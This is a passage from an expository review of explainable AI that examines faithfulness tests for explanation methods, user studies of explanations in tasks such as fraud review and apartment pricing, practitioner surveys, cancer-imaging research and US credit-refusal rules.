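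Whether a readable model can match a black box on text depends on the task. A person can read a classifier that counts words, and in the AxBench tests described above, counting words detected concepts almost as well as the best trained detectors. For writing essays or programs, no readable model is available to compare with a large language model, which leaves the question of whether explanations of the black box are correct.

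### Removing features

The most common faithfulness tests are masking tests, which usually work as follows:

1. Explain a prediction and rank the features by importance.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as a grey patch in a photograph.
3. Run the model again and record how far the output falls.
4. Continue down the ranking, then compare the result with removing features in a random order.

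Removing the missed payment first lowers the refused applicant's risk from 70% to 20%, and then removing the debt lowers it to 10%. If the debt is removed first, the risk falls to 30% and then to 10%. The risk falls faster in the first case, so explanations that rank the missed payment above the debt score better on the test.

Researchers have turned this idea into several scores. Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *XAI_EVALS*, define three of them for a software package:

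- Faithfulness: multiply the size of each feature's attribution by the change in output when that feature changes, then take the average.
- Comprehensiveness: how far the output falls without the most important features.
- Sufficiency: how far the output falls when only the most important features remain.

Such formulas need checking as much as the explanations do. The lender's Shapley values of 25 and 35 get a faithfulness score of (25 × 40 + 35 × 50) ÷ 2 = 1,375, and the most local surrogate's values of 40 and 50 get 2,050. Doubling the Shapley values would raise their score to 2,750, higher than the surrogate's, without making them any more faithful. Seth and colleagues also describe a high sufficiency score as good, although their formula gives a lower number when the important features are enough to reproduce the prediction.

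The more serious problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised, is that the altered case may be unlike any the model has seen. If high debt and store cards always go together, and a researcher changes "high debt" to "no" but leaves the card, the form describes someone who doesn't exist. The network never had to learn a sensible answer for such people, so it might output 5% or 90%. A large change in the output could mean that debt matters, or only that the network is responding erratically to an unfamiliar input.

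Rawal, Fu and colleagues add in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) that the test can be circular. It alters the inputs, as LIME and SHAP do, so it may give higher scores to explanations from methods that alter them in a similar way.

### Randomizing the weights and retraining

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that changes the model rather than the input. A researcher explains a prediction, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and explains it again. Randomizing the weights erases everything the network learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change. According to the summary in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), many methods produced identical attributions both times.

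Nauta and colleagues explain why people looking at saliency maps had not noticed that some would look the same for a network that had learned nothing. These maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture, and an outline of a dog looks like a plausible reason for the label "dog".

This test can only expose bad explanations. A method that returned random numbers would pass, because its output would change whenever the network did. Nauta and colleagues therefore call passing it a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. They also recommend randomizing the weights several times, in case two explanations look alike by chance. In a related test, researchers shuffle the labels in the training data, train a new model on the shuffled data, and check that its explanations differ from the original model's.

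Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to solve the problem of unnatural inputs by retraining. Their test removes the supposedly important features from every training and test case, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy is lost. Because the new model is trained on cases with those features missing, the altered test cases resemble its training data. If accuracy drops a lot, the removed features contained information that the model could not find elsewhere.

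The test is flawed because it measures a different model from the one the explanation described. Suppose the lender's network uses debt and ignores store cards, and an explanation correctly gives debt a large share. When the researchers delete the debt column and retrain, the new network uses store cards instead and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation appears to have picked an unimportant feature. Retraining for every method and every number of removed features also takes a lot of computation.

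Another approach is to build a test where researchers already know the right answer. Tan and colleagues trained models with one feature that contained only noise and so was useless for prediction. At test time, the researchers changed that feature so that it tracked the model's output. The model should still ignore the feature, and a faithful explanation should give it no importance, but LIME and SHAP tended to rate it as important.

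This test is useful, but part of Tan and colleagues' score for it penalizes an explanation when a feature's attribution rises and falls with the model's output as that feature changes. In an additive model, a feature's true contribution also rises and falls with the output in this way. An explanation that gave the correct contributions, read directly from the model's own curves, would therefore get the worst possible mark on that part of the score.

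### When explanations disagree

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. Rawal and colleagues show four explanations of a neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. SHAP and integrated gradients both treat the patient's glucose level as evidence for diabetes, but they disagree about body mass index, which SHAP treats as evidence against diabetes and integrated gradients treats as evidence for it.

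Rawal and colleagues describe conflicts between explanations as common. To measure them, researchers often use scores that Krishna and colleagues developed, such as the share of top features that appear in both explanations, or the share that also have the same rank or the same sign. These scores need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If a model has eight features and each explanation lists its top four, two random lists will on average share two features, which is 50% agreement, and have the same feature at the same rank in only 12.5% of positions.

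Disagreement also doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. The refused applicant's Shapley values rank the missed payment first when the comparison is with someone who has only high debt, and debt first when it is with someone who has only a missed payment. The two explanations have zero agreement on the top feature, but both are exact. Explanations can also agree perfectly on every measure of rank and sign when they are answers to different questions, as with values of 25 and 35 in one and 40 and 50 in the other.

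Some benchmarks use a linear model to try to settle disagreements, treating its weights as the correct explanation. Rawal and colleagues give an example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Any explanation that gives both features positive values in the right order gets full marks, and it would still do so if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, though these are very different models. The weights also aren't always the correct explanation for an individual. If income has a large weight but an applicant's income is average, its Shapley value relative to the average applicant is zero, which the benchmark would count as a mistake.

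Rawal and colleagues propose a method called AXE, which measures how well the features an explanation ranks highest predict, on their own, the model's output on real cases. They chose this standard because experiments with users suggest that an explanation is useful when it helps people predict what the model will do. AXE requires no correct explanation for comparison and no altered inputs.

AXE avoids impossible applicants, but it can't identify which of two features the model uses if they always occur together. An explanation that attributed the applicant's refusal to their store card would score as well as one that attributed it to their debt, since both predict the network's decisions equally well. Showing that the network ignores the card requires changing the card but not the debt, which produces an impossible applicant. A credit officer predicting decisions for real people may not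 need to know which feature the network uses, but a developer checking for a forbidden feature does. People can also manipulate explanations to hide the use of such a feature.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

Faithfulness is only one of the properties people want from an explanation. Nauta and colleagues collected twelve from the literature and gave each a name beginning with "Co".

| Property | What it means |
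|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the model. |
| Completeness | It covers all of the model's behaviour. |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations. |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations. |
| Contrastivity | It shows why the model gave this output and not another. |
| Covariate complexity | It uses features that people understand, combined in simple ways. |
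| Compactness | It is short. |
| Composition | Its format and wording are clear. |
| Confidence | It indicates how certain the model or the explanation is. |
| Context | It suits the user's needs and knowledge. |
| Coherence | It fits what people already know or believe. |
| Controllability | The user can adjust or question it. |

Several of these properties can conflict. An explanation that names only one feature is compact but may be incomplete. Coherence can conflict with correctness, since a correct map for the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow would highlight the snow, which would look wrong to anyone who expected it to highlight the wolf.

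Nauta and colleagues used the list to review 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. One paper in three supported its method only with anecdotes, usually a few examples that looked reasonable and may have been picked for that reason. Another 58% included some quantitative test. Most of these measured only one or two of the twelve properties, and those that measured just one often measured coherence, the property most easily mistaken for correctness.

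Only 22% of the papers included a study with users, and 23% of those studies involved experts in the subject, so about one paper in twenty tested its method with experts. The share of papers that relied only on anecdotes fell over the period, and the more recent survey of 617 papers suggests that faithfulness tests have become common. Still, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) finds no accepted measure for deciding which of two similar methods is better.

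### Whether interpretable models need these tests

Some papers in Nauta and colleagues' review include no evaluation because their authors considered the model interpretable by design. This is reasonable for the lender's four-row table, since the table itself makes the decisions.

But the exemption applies only to the whole model, which people may not be able to read. For the additive model with 4,456 terms, the short list of terms that people read for one patient is a summary, so it needs a test of completeness, such as measuring the share of the prediction that the listed terms account for.

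Rudin has a partial answer for large models. A lender could refuse anyone who meets any of several hundred conditions, such as "a recent missed payment and high debt". The full list would be unreadable, but a refused applicant would need to see only one condition they met, which would be a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. However, the applicant might also meet five others. They could pay off the debt, apply again and still be refused, so a faithful reason may be a poor guide to what to do next.

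A short model can also be hard to understand if its features are. Suppose the lender replaces its table with the rule "refuse anyone whose score is above 0.6", where a neural network produces the score. The rule is exact, but the applicant learns almost nothing from it. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a more helpful design, KernelICL, in which a foundation model predicts from a weighted vote of past cases that people can inspect. With a similar number of cases to inspect, one version was about five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary nearest-neighbour method.

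At the most accurate settings, between 11% and 29% of the past cases effectively counted in each vote. With 400 old loans, a credit officer would have to read at least 44 of them to check one decision, or accept lower accuracy to read fewer. The officer also can't see how the network measures similarity, so there still needs to be evidence that these loans resemble the applicant's in a meaningful way.

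Prototype networks have the same problem, and it is easier to miss because a network may match two birds' heads by colour while a viewer assumes it matched them by shape. Researchers could test this by changing the head's colour but not its shape and checking whether the similarity score drops. If it does, the network was using colour, and the viewer's explanation was false even though the model is interpretable.

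Nauta and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion that models described as interpretable should meet the same standards as post-hoc methods. They also list a test for models with built-in explanations, such as a network that shows the attention weight it gives each word. Researchers scramble those weights and check whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the output didn't depend on them.

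None of these tests would detect when people misread a faithful explanation, as they did in a study by Bell and colleagues. When participants were shown a decision tree and asked which feature mattered most to the model, many chose the one at the top, whether or not it was the right answer. The diagram was perfectly faithful to the model, and the participants had received detailed instructions on how to read it.

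## Experiments with people

Researchers test models and explanations on people. An experiment might show credit officers a lender's model and its recommendation for each applicant. Researchers measure several outcomes in such experiments, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

- Understanding is how well the officers know what the model does. Researchers often test it by asking people to predict the model's output for a new case.
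- Trust is how much confidence the officers say they have in the model, or in the decisions they make with it.
- Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.
- Decision quality is how good the officers' final decisions are. Some studies also count the time they take.

If the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, officers who accept every recommendation make 80 correct decisions. Officers who accept 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones also make 80. Both groups are equally accurate overall, but officers who accept every recommendation never catch an error.

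### Clear and hidden versions of one model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

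In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. Most of them guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the real price, while a comparison group worked without a model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. The published test statistics imply a large advantage over the other groups, roughly 0.9 standard deviations. People who saw all eight weights did worse than everyone else, including those who saw none.

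This better understanding did not lead to better decisions. People followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although copying the model would have made them more accurate on average.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had similar results.

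For the third experiment, the researchers asked people to estimate every price before they saw the model. They could then measure how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

A credit officer who first estimates a risk of 40%, sees a prediction of 70% and settles on 55% has moved half the distance to the prediction, so the weight of advice is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. The clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model again had about the same influence on people's estimates. People who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the mistake this time, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartment for themselves.

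The fourth experiment tested whether the weights had distracted people. Among participants who received no warning, those who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. A lender could add such a warning to either kind of model.

These experiments compare showing people a simple model with hiding it from them. Participants who couldn't see the model got no post-hoc explanation, so the experiments don't test whether an interpretable model helps people more than an explained black box. The advantage in understanding may also depend on the model having only two features, since Bell and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between somewhat larger interpretable models and black boxes.

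Other simple models may be harder to read than a linear regression. In logistic regression, for example, the weights add up to the logarithm of the odds, so adding one to that sum raises a 10% risk to 23% but a 50% risk to 73%. Even experts can misinterpret explanations of such models, according to *Are logistic models really interpretable*.

### Data scientists with an additive model or SHAP

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches more directly in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They watched eleven data scientists each examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model and its charts, and five used SHAP to explain a set of boosted trees.

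The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the eleven participants noticed anything odd. One participant saw the jump, could not explain it, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

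Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those with the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately than those with SHAP, and they reported more confidence in their understanding and less mental effort. This is some of the best evidence that people find an interpretable model easier to understand than a post-hoc explanation. However, the software packages also draw different charts, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of the methods themselves. Neither part of the research included a group without a tool, so we can't tell how much either tool helped.

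About half of those surveyed saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions. Of all participants, only 18.3% rated the model low for deployment, and 5.6% could accurately describe the meaning of the scores in an explanation of a single prediction. Participants with more experience of machine learning tended to read the charts better and to be more cautious about deployment.

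### Fraud analysts

To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers have to compare a prediction that comes with an explanation to the same prediction alone. In a well-known medical study, five anaesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with a system that included SHAP explanations than without the system. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out that the study did not test the system without the explanations, so the predictions may account for the whole improvement.

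Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested how a model's risk score and explanations affected three professional fraud analysts reviewing card payments to an online retailer. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, seeing the score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same analysts, on payments they had not seen before, and made it more realistic. In the earlier study, half of the payments were fraudulent, but the true rate among payments sent for review was 15%. Analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions. For a $100 payment, their formula counts a loss of $300 if the payment is fraudulent and the analyst lets it through, and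 $80 if it is legitimate and the analyst blocks it.

The analysts reviewed 500 payments in each of seven conditions. Two of these used placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. One named features at random, and the other named irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
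|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate. It didn't significantly reduce the revenue lost, because the improvement came almost entirely from blocking fewer legitimate payments, and blocking a legitimate payment is the cheaper kind of error. Adding a real explanation to the score made no significant difference to accuracy or revenue, and the analysts took longer with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. The explanations did make them feel more certain, and they were sure of 36% of their decisions with the score and LIME, compared with 24%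 with the score alone.

The analysts rated the placebo explanations much lower than the real ones but performed about as well with either. In interviews, they said the explanations helped them see which details to focus on, though they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

This is strong evidence against assuming that explanations help, but it doesn't prove that they had no effect. There were only three analysts, and 500 payments contain about 75 frauds, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos. The retailer's model was a random forest throughout, so the study didn't test whether the analysts would have done better with an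 interpretable model.

### Matching documents

Conference organizers have to match each submitted paper to suitable reviewers, and often start with a model that scores how similar the paper is to each reviewer's past work. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, wanted to know what additional information would help. Organizers are hard to recruit, so the researchers instead recruited 271 people online to read a short summary and choose which of three news articles it described. Everyone saw the model's similarity scores, and four of the five groups also saw highlighted text.

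On the hard questions, the three articles covered the same topic and differed only in details. The highest-scoring article was the right one only a third of the time, which is no better than guessing.

| Help in addition to the scores | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Automatic summary of each article | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

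SHAP reduced accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and highlighting the sentences closest in meaning raised it by 12. SHAP showed which words had affected the model's score, and these weren't necessarily the words that people needed to check. For one summary about a volcano, a rise in river levels identified the right article, but SHAP did not visibly highlight that detail. The more successful method only points people to the relevant parts of each article and doesn't explain the model.

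Most participants in every group said the highlights were helpful, including those whose accuracy had fallen. If the researchers had asked only for opinions, SHAP would have seemed successful.

In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), two of the researchers, conclude from this study and the fraud study that designers should provide information suited to a particular task instead of general-purpose explanations. The matching study supports that for its own task, but it tested crowdworkers with news articles, and organizers who know their reviewers might use the highlights differently.

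### When explanations add information

Some explanations improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments by estimating how much information about the right answer an explanation could add to what people were already using. In an experiment on deceptive text, all three explanations reliably improved people's decisions. In the other experiment, where people judged whether a text was positive or negative, explanations helped little. According to the reanalysis, this was to be expected because the explanations contained hardly any information that people lacked.

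By the same reasoning, a credit officer who has already seen a missed payment on the form learns nothing from an explanation that mentions it. This may also be why the fraud analysts gained so little, since Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signs of fraud as the analysts did.

Chen and Talwalkar describe an inexpensive way to check for this problem in advance. Researchers train a second model to do the user's task with the information the user would see, including the explanation, and measure its accuracy. In the fraud setting, the results of this test matched the analysts' negative results. The test measures only whether the information needed for the task is present, so it can rule out a useless explanation but can't show that people would benefit from a good one.

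If people are worse than the AI at a task, an explanation that leads them to accept its answers more often will raise their accuracy, even if they become no better at spotting its mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a study in which participants saw the AI's prediction first and the explanation afterwards. When the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%. The study found no evidence to support the DARPA programme's report that explanations are especially helpful when the AI is wrong. However, the estimate is imprecise and is compatible with a fairly large difference in either direction.

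Human and AI judgements can also be combined without either advising the other. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) brought together 16 tests of AI advice with explanations, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people, and compared the results with those of a procedure that combines independent human and AI judgements. This procedure was more accurate in 11 tests, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three came from an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right 51.1% of the time, so their independent judgements could add almost nothing.

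This was a reanalysis of existing data, and an organization using the procedure would have to collect judgements before showing anyone the AI's answer. But it suggests that some AI systems that give explanations waste what people know by influencing them too early. Similarly, in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, asking people for their own estimates first removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

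Results also depend on details that have little to do with the explanation method. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed people an AI's predictions about business processes, described its accuracy as either low or high, and explained the predictions with feature importance, rules or counterfactuals. Both the stated accuracy and the explanation style had significant effects.

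*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarizes the survey's findings as often inconsistent on trust, usability, understanding and performance. It also describes an experiment in which explanations of single predictions did no more for performance or trust than a number showing the AI's confidence. Such a number is a useful baseline because a lender could display it more easily than an explanation.

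### How rare and how good the studies are

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, tested their explanations on people.

That percentage is probably a lower bound, because Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would miss a paper that mentioned a "user study" but used none of the other phrases. The abstract of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' paper would not match, even though it reports experiments with 3,800 participants, and neither would the abstract of Amarasinghe and colleagues' study of fraud analysts.

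Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. Other surveys have found higher shares in narrower collections, including 11% of the papers from three machine learning conferences. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found user studies in 36 of 117 papers on counterfactuals, or 31%. But many of those studies tested counterfactuals in general. Of 100 papers that proposed a method, only seven compared it with another method in a user study, so a lender would have had very little evidence for choosing between two counterfactual algorithms.

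Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers that included user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. This is another sign that the 0.7% is too low. The two results are compatible, since Suh and colleagues measured how many papers test explanations on people, while the 2025 paper examined how well they do it.

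Pičulin and colleagues sharply criticize the quality of the studies, because most had no baseline or no placebo explanations, and their participants and tasks bore little resemblance to real use. Without a placebo, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the content of an explanation or just to having one. That distinction affected the interpretation of the fraud study.

Suh and colleagues found similar problems in the 128 papers they examined. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether something seemed explainable, or compared a new method with an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

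Making a study realistic can be difficult. For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers needed a task on which both people and the AI were good but fallible, but simple models kept getting more than 95% of the cases right. They therefore wrote the AI's suggestions themselves in the first round. In the second, they used a real model but limited its training so that it would make enough mistakes.

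### Whether every method needs a user study

Biecek and Samek object when reviewers demand a user study for every new method. Some explanations help developers find faults before release, and lay users never see them. Testing these explanations on lay users would reveal little about whether they help developers, and requiring such studies could keep useful but complicated methods from being published. A study with the right task can still mislead if it has the wrong participants, as when inexperienced medical students test explanations meant for expert radiologists.

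This is a good argument against testing every method on lay users, but not against all testing on people. Developers are the users of a debugging tool, and Kaur and colleagues' results show that data scientists can misread their tools and miss serious faults while feeling confident. Biecek and Samek themselves say that a method is good if it provides a measurable benefit, which may differ between a lay user, a radiologist and a developer. If the claimed benefit is that developers find more faults, researchers need to count the faults that developers find.

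Researchers can evaluate some methods without experiments with people. If a program repairs a model automatically and nobody reads its explanations, researchers can test the repaired model instead. Suh and colleagues also accept that broad user studies are probably unnecessary when researchers use explanations to discover scientific principles, because experts can check the principles directly.

Suh and colleagues are less willing to exempt models from testing with people when their designers call them explainable by design. Some papers gave that label as a reason for not testing on people. Others had consulted experts while building the model but never tested whether those experts understood the result. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped to design.

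A suitable test for developers can be small. The lender could train several networks, make some of them depend on a forbidden feature, and ask its developers to identify the faulty ones with and without the explanation tool. It would also have to count how often they called a sound network faulty, because a tool that made them suspect every network would also lead them to identify every faulty one.

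## What practitioners and deployed systems show

Experiments test explanations on tasks that researchers choose. Surveys, interviews and reviews of particular industries are weaker evidence than experiments on whether explanations work, but they show which methods people choose, who sees the results and how often anyone checks them.

### A survey of 43 users

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had tried to make a model understandable. Of these, 34 used post-hoc methods and nine used only interpretable models. Nine of the 34 also used interpretable models, so half of the 18 people who used interpretable models combined them with post-hoc explanations, as Leblanc recommends.

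| | Only interpretable models (9 people) | Post-hoc methods (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The method helped significantly | 7 (77.8%) | 15 (44.1%) |
| The method helped moderately | 2 (22.2%) | 11 (32.4%) |
| Ran a user study | 3 (33.3%) | 4 (11.8%) |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 0 | 12 (35.3%) |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 5 (55.6%) | 15 (44.1%) |
| Did not know how to check quality | 3 (33.3%) | 15 (44.1%) |
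| Chose the method partly for its rigorous research backing | 6 (66.7%) | 10 (29.4%) |

Nine people are too few to show that this group is more satisfied or more careful, though it looks that way. Each person counts for 11 percentage points. Nine people picked at random from the 43 would have about an 8% chance of including at least seven of the 22 who said "helped significantly", and about a 15% chance of including at least three of the seven who ran user studies. The survey also asked many questions, so a few large gaps will usually turn up by chance.

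Respondents also chose their own methods, so those who used an interpretable model may have had a problem that suited one. All of the nine had at least three years' experience in machine learning, while about a quarter of the 34 had less. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. Feeling helped is also weak evidence of being helped, since people in the document-matching experiment praised highlights that had made them less accurate.

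The rows on checking are hard to compare for another reason. Asked how they had evaluated the correctness of their explanations, some of the nine replied that their model was interpretable anyway, and others seem to have read "correctness" as usefulness to experts in the subject. Nobody in that group needed to measure whether an explanation matched its model, so their lack of quantitative measures doesn't suggest carelessness. It is more worrying that eight of the 34 could have had post-hoc explanations that were wrong about the model. They either assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, or did not check them and weren't sure.

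### Who receives explanations

Early interviews suggested that organizations used explanations mostly internally. Bhatt and colleagues' *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) found that explanations mainly helped engineers debug models and were seldom shown to the people the models affected. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 industry practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) and found that interpretability often helped build trust between colleagues with different jobs, and trust in the model.

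In the newer survey, engineers and researchers were still the most common audience for explanations. Of the 34 people who used post-hoc methods, 21 meant their explanations for people who work on machine learning, 17 for experts in other subjects and 10 for people with no expertise (they could choose more than one audience). Their usual aims were to understand patterns in data, increase trust and debug models. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. The monitors that AI companies build from a language model's internals are also mainly for the developer.

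*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* reports interviews with fifteen people, held between December 2023 and September 2024. Most wanted explanations so that they could justify a model's outputs to users or clients. One said doctors and patients were afraid to rely on a model that gave no reasons. Explanation was a main requirement in seven interviewees' projects and optional in five. Those who had to provide it included interviewees working in finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs.

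All fifteen used methods that alter the input and watch the output, usually SHAP or LIME, and eleven said their methods were not good enough for their purposes. In the survey, 26 of 34 people said that post-hoc methods had helped significantly or moderately. The two findings may be compatible, since a tool can help an engineer find a bug and still fall short of what a client wants.

The most common complaints in the survey, each from 15 of the 34 respondents, were not knowing how to check an explanation and having trouble explaining the results to end users. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work. In the interviews, people described explanations that made sense to them but not to their clients, and engineers who knew too little medicine to judge an explanation of a medical text. Others found the methods too slow for live systems or used software packages that nobody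 maintained. Some in industry could not tell what new rules such as the EU's AI Act required of them.

Ease of use seems to matter more than evidence when people choose a method. In the survey, 18 of the 34 participants chose a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 partly because it was popular, and 10 partly because of rigorous research. This may partly explain why SHAP and LIME remain so common despite the problems researchers have found with them.

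Interviewees also said that interpretable models tend to perform worse, which they considered a serious problem in medicine and law, where they need both accuracy and explanations. The interviews did not test this belief. It is often plausible for text, but the benchmarks on tabular data show that the loss may be large, small or absent, so a lender should measure it before giving up on an interpretable model.

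### Cancer imaging

Medicine is a useful case because researchers have published many explained models, which a radiologist can, in principle, check. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024 that applied explanation methods or interpretable models to scans such as mammograms and CT images. More than half appeared in 2024.

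Most studies (305) used only post-hoc methods, 45 combined them with interpretable models, and 21 used interpretable models alone. Of these 21, nine used deep networks with some readable structure, such as prototypes, and three used additive or sparse linear models. Most of the post-hoc studies used heat maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, or measures of feature importance, such as SHAP.

In 178 of the 371 studies (48%), the researchers reported no validation of their explanations. The other 193 used undemanding checks. The most common, in 104 studies, was to ask clinicians or other users whether the explanations made sense, typically by comparing them with how a doctor would reason. Only ten used quantitative measures, and according to Fotopoulos and colleagues, most of these assessed the model's predictions instead of its explanations.

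Radiologists can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they are poorly placed to judge whether it is faithful, because a faithful heat map will look wrong to them if the network relies on the wrong part of the scan. In Nauta and colleagues' terms, the clinicians were mostly judging coherence, and a hospital that relied on their approval could miss a dangerous fault.

These figures describe publications, and few of the models were in use in hospitals. In 45 studies, the researchers reported connecting their model fully or partly to a decision support system, which is software that advises clinicians. The share rose from 6% of the studies published up to 2023 to 17% of those from 2024. A further 69 studies from 2024 only discussed or planned such a connection. A partial connection may be no more than a working prototype. Fotopoulos and colleagues describe the 34 studies from 2024 that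 reported a connection as "full or partial" integration in one place and as actual deployment in another, but they also conclude that few systems reached real clinical use. The number that helped to treat patients is therefore unknown, though it is probably well below 45.

Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 717 AI-enabled radiology devices with US marketing approval. Only 33 had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers set up the test before collecting the results, and only 56 included a human in the loop. These figures suggest that even for approved products, there is little public evidence on how doctors and the software perform together. A hospital would need that evidence before paying extra for explanations, though the figures don't show how many of the devices offer them.

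### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

In credit, unlike in medicine, the law has long required lenders to give reasons. In the United States, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or inform the applicant of their right to receive them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not allow vague reasons, such as that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

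A readable rule may therefore not be enough. If the rule is a cutoff on a neural network's score, the lender still has to find out what produced the score.

In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, and must name a factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB also explained, in a 2011 version of its guidance on the sample forms, that ticking the nearest reason on a form does not meet the duty.

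The duty is limited in other ways. The CFPB thinks that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The refused applicant could therefore receive a lawful notice that lists debt and payment history but leaves out that clearing the debt would have been enough for approval.

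The requirement of accuracy makes faithfulness a legal matter and affects which version of Shapley values a lender can use. Filling in absent features from matching people gave points to the store card, which the network ignored, so a lender that listed the card as a reason would be naming a factor that had no effect on the score. Filling in features separately avoids this error.

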